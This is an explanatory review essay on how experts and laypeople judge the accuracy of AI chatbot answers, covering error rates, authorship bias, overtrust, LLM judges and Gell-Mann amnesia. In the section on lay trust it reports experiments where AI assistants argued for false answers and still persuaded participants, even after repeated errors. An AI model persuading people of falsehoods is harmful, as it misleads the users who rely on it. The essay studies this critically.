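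Specialists may also get worse answers because they ask harder questions. Suppose that an answer contains 30 claims, and that each claim is right 98% of the time when the question is easier but 94% of the time when a specialist asks it. A reader who spots 80% of errors would then notice at least one in 38% of the answers to easier questions and 77% of the answers to specialists' questions. Getting better at spotting errors would have a smaller effect, since even a perfect reader would find an error in only 45% of the answers to easier questions.

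Users' reports can't distinguish between the two explanations. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said that ChatGPT often made errors on highly specific or technical topics, and that they could spot errors more easily when they knew the subject. The technical topics they asked about may also have been the subjects they knew well. The experts' marks from 2023 can't distinguish between the explanations either, because several of their niche questions did not depend on rare facts.

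Experts may also want more than a correct answer. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes answers to a question about detecting an unusual gravitational wave. Most were bland accounts of how the detectors work. Some proposed bizarre methods that overlooked things anyone on the experiment would know, such as that nobody can turn the huge detectors to face a source or predict when and where a wave will come from.

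The paper is otherwise fairly positive about models. It compares their usual output to the work universities ask of undergraduates, who are expected to reproduce accepted wisdom with suitable sources. Such an answer could earn a student a good mark but be useless to a physicist, who already knows the accepted view and wants to know what colleagues are arguing about.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

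Prejudice against machines can affect a grade only if the grader knows or suspects that a machine wrote the text, and experts are often bad at telling. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, where guessing would give 50%. In two surgery studies, each with eight reviewers, they also struggled to tell AI-written abstracts or application statements from human ones.

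Authorship labels change some people's opinions. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers who knew nothing about the authors gave AI-written poems an average of 5.30 out of 7, and human ones 4.18. Readers rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people judged literary passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, and also showed a bias towards text labelled as human. Judges could praise a feature in a passage labelled as human and criticise the same feature in one labelled as AI.

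But the effect doesn't always appear. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant difference for short stories. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI 4.52, and those without a label 4.37.

All three experiments concern literature, where readers may care about the author's experience. A label might matter less to a pharmacist grading an answer about a drug dose, or it might matter more if it prompts the pharmacist to check the dose carefully. The careful check would make the grade more accurate as well as lower.

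In blinded studies of professional work, experts give mixed verdicts on AI, as one would expect if they were mostly responding to quality. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many AI patches without knowing their origin, although they may have recognised some of the human ones. Heart specialists who compared literature searches without knowing which tool had found each article rated ChatGPT-5's choices highest, and prejudice can't easily explain either this result or METR's.

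### Do laypeople trust models too much?

Laypeople may judge models too leniently, even if experts judge them too harshly. In the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that readers take fluent language as a sign of truth, an error he and his colleagues call "epistemia".

Some experiments support this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants tried to persuade people of answers to scientific reasoning questions, and sometimes argued for false ones. When participants got feedback on the right answers, they trusted an unreliable assistant less, but an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time.

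Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones when it gave no explanation or sources. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so these figures don't describe everyday use. They do show that people can accept a false answer when it matches a common misconception, which is where a specialist would disagree with a layperson.

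None of these experiments had experts and laypeople rate the same answers, so they can't show how much the two groups' ratings differ. An experiment with AI judges offers a rough analogy. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had weaker and stronger models judge a small model's answers to factual questions, with and without its thinking. Only 23% of the answers were right.

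| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: without → with thinking | Right answers rejected: without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

*Calculated from published shares of all answers.*

The fluent thinking led the weak judge to accept most of the wrong answers. The strong judge used it to find errors, but also became much more likely to reject a right answer. People may behave differently, but if they behave similarly, an expert who reads a long explanation could catch errors better than a layperson and still reject too many right answers.

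### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) introduced the term "Gell-Mann amnesia" in a speech. It describes a reader who finds a newspaper article on a subject they know well full of errors, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, as if wet streets caused rain, then turns the page and believes the report on foreign affairs. Crichton had once discussed this with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that a famous name would make the effect sound more important.

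Crichton's account was an anecdote, and he said at the start of the speech that he would offer opinions without factual support. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a forum post, describes a different experience, since its writer has not found the best newspapers to be wrong about the writer's own field.

The closest test with AI is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system had a different, fixed accuracy on each task, and participants repeatedly estimated how accurate it was.

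People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, so they carried over less than half of what they had learned. Within each task, they also changed their minds at only about half the rate they should have according to probability theory.

Together, these two habits could make experts seem to forget the errors they have seen. Suppose a pharmacologist sees errors that should lower their estimate of a model's accuracy by 20 points. If they adjust at half the proper rate, they lower it by 10, and their estimate for a history question drops by only 3 or 4.

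But this may be reasonable, because a model's accuracy can vary greatly between tasks. By contrast, the same editors oversee a whole newspaper, so a bad science page is some evidence against the foreign pages. Biswas and colleagues treat judging a model afresh on each task as the rational choice. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that people often do this. They asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

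Neither study recruited experts and showed them errors in their own fields, so Gell-Mann amnesia remains untested in its original sense. Some users report the opposite habit, such as a participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) who would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions, especially on subjects they knew nothing about. In that study, 49% of participants said encountering hallucinations had not changed their trust in models, and 31% described a significant loss of trust.

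### When the expert is wrong or out of date

Experts sometimes give an answer a low mark for reasons other than a mistake by the model. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. When engineers solved Gull and colleagues' problems by hand, 45 of their 504 comparable results differed from the reference answer by more than 1%. Some of those differences may have come from faulty problems, since the engineers also rejected several templates in the first round. In *TheoPhysEval*, several answers that graders had marked wrong were correct.

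Models can also beat experts at tasks that require intuition about a field. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models did better than neuroscientists on BrainBench, a test of predicting what studies had found. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Versions trained to hold a conversation did worse than the original versions, so an expert who had used only a chatbot might have underestimated what the underlying model had learned. But BrainBench didn't test explanation, and the same neuroscientists might still have found a chatbot's account of their field shallow.

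Finally, many published verdicts concern models that have since been surpassed. Cash and Oppenheimer supported theirs by noting that ChatGPT often failed at simple addition. They expected chatbots to improve, and within two years AI systems were resolving open problems in mathematics. If people revise their opinions of AI as slowly as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did, an expert who had a bad experience in 2024 may still underrate a much better model today. This can't explain complaints about the newest models, such as those from Epoch AI's staff in November 2026.
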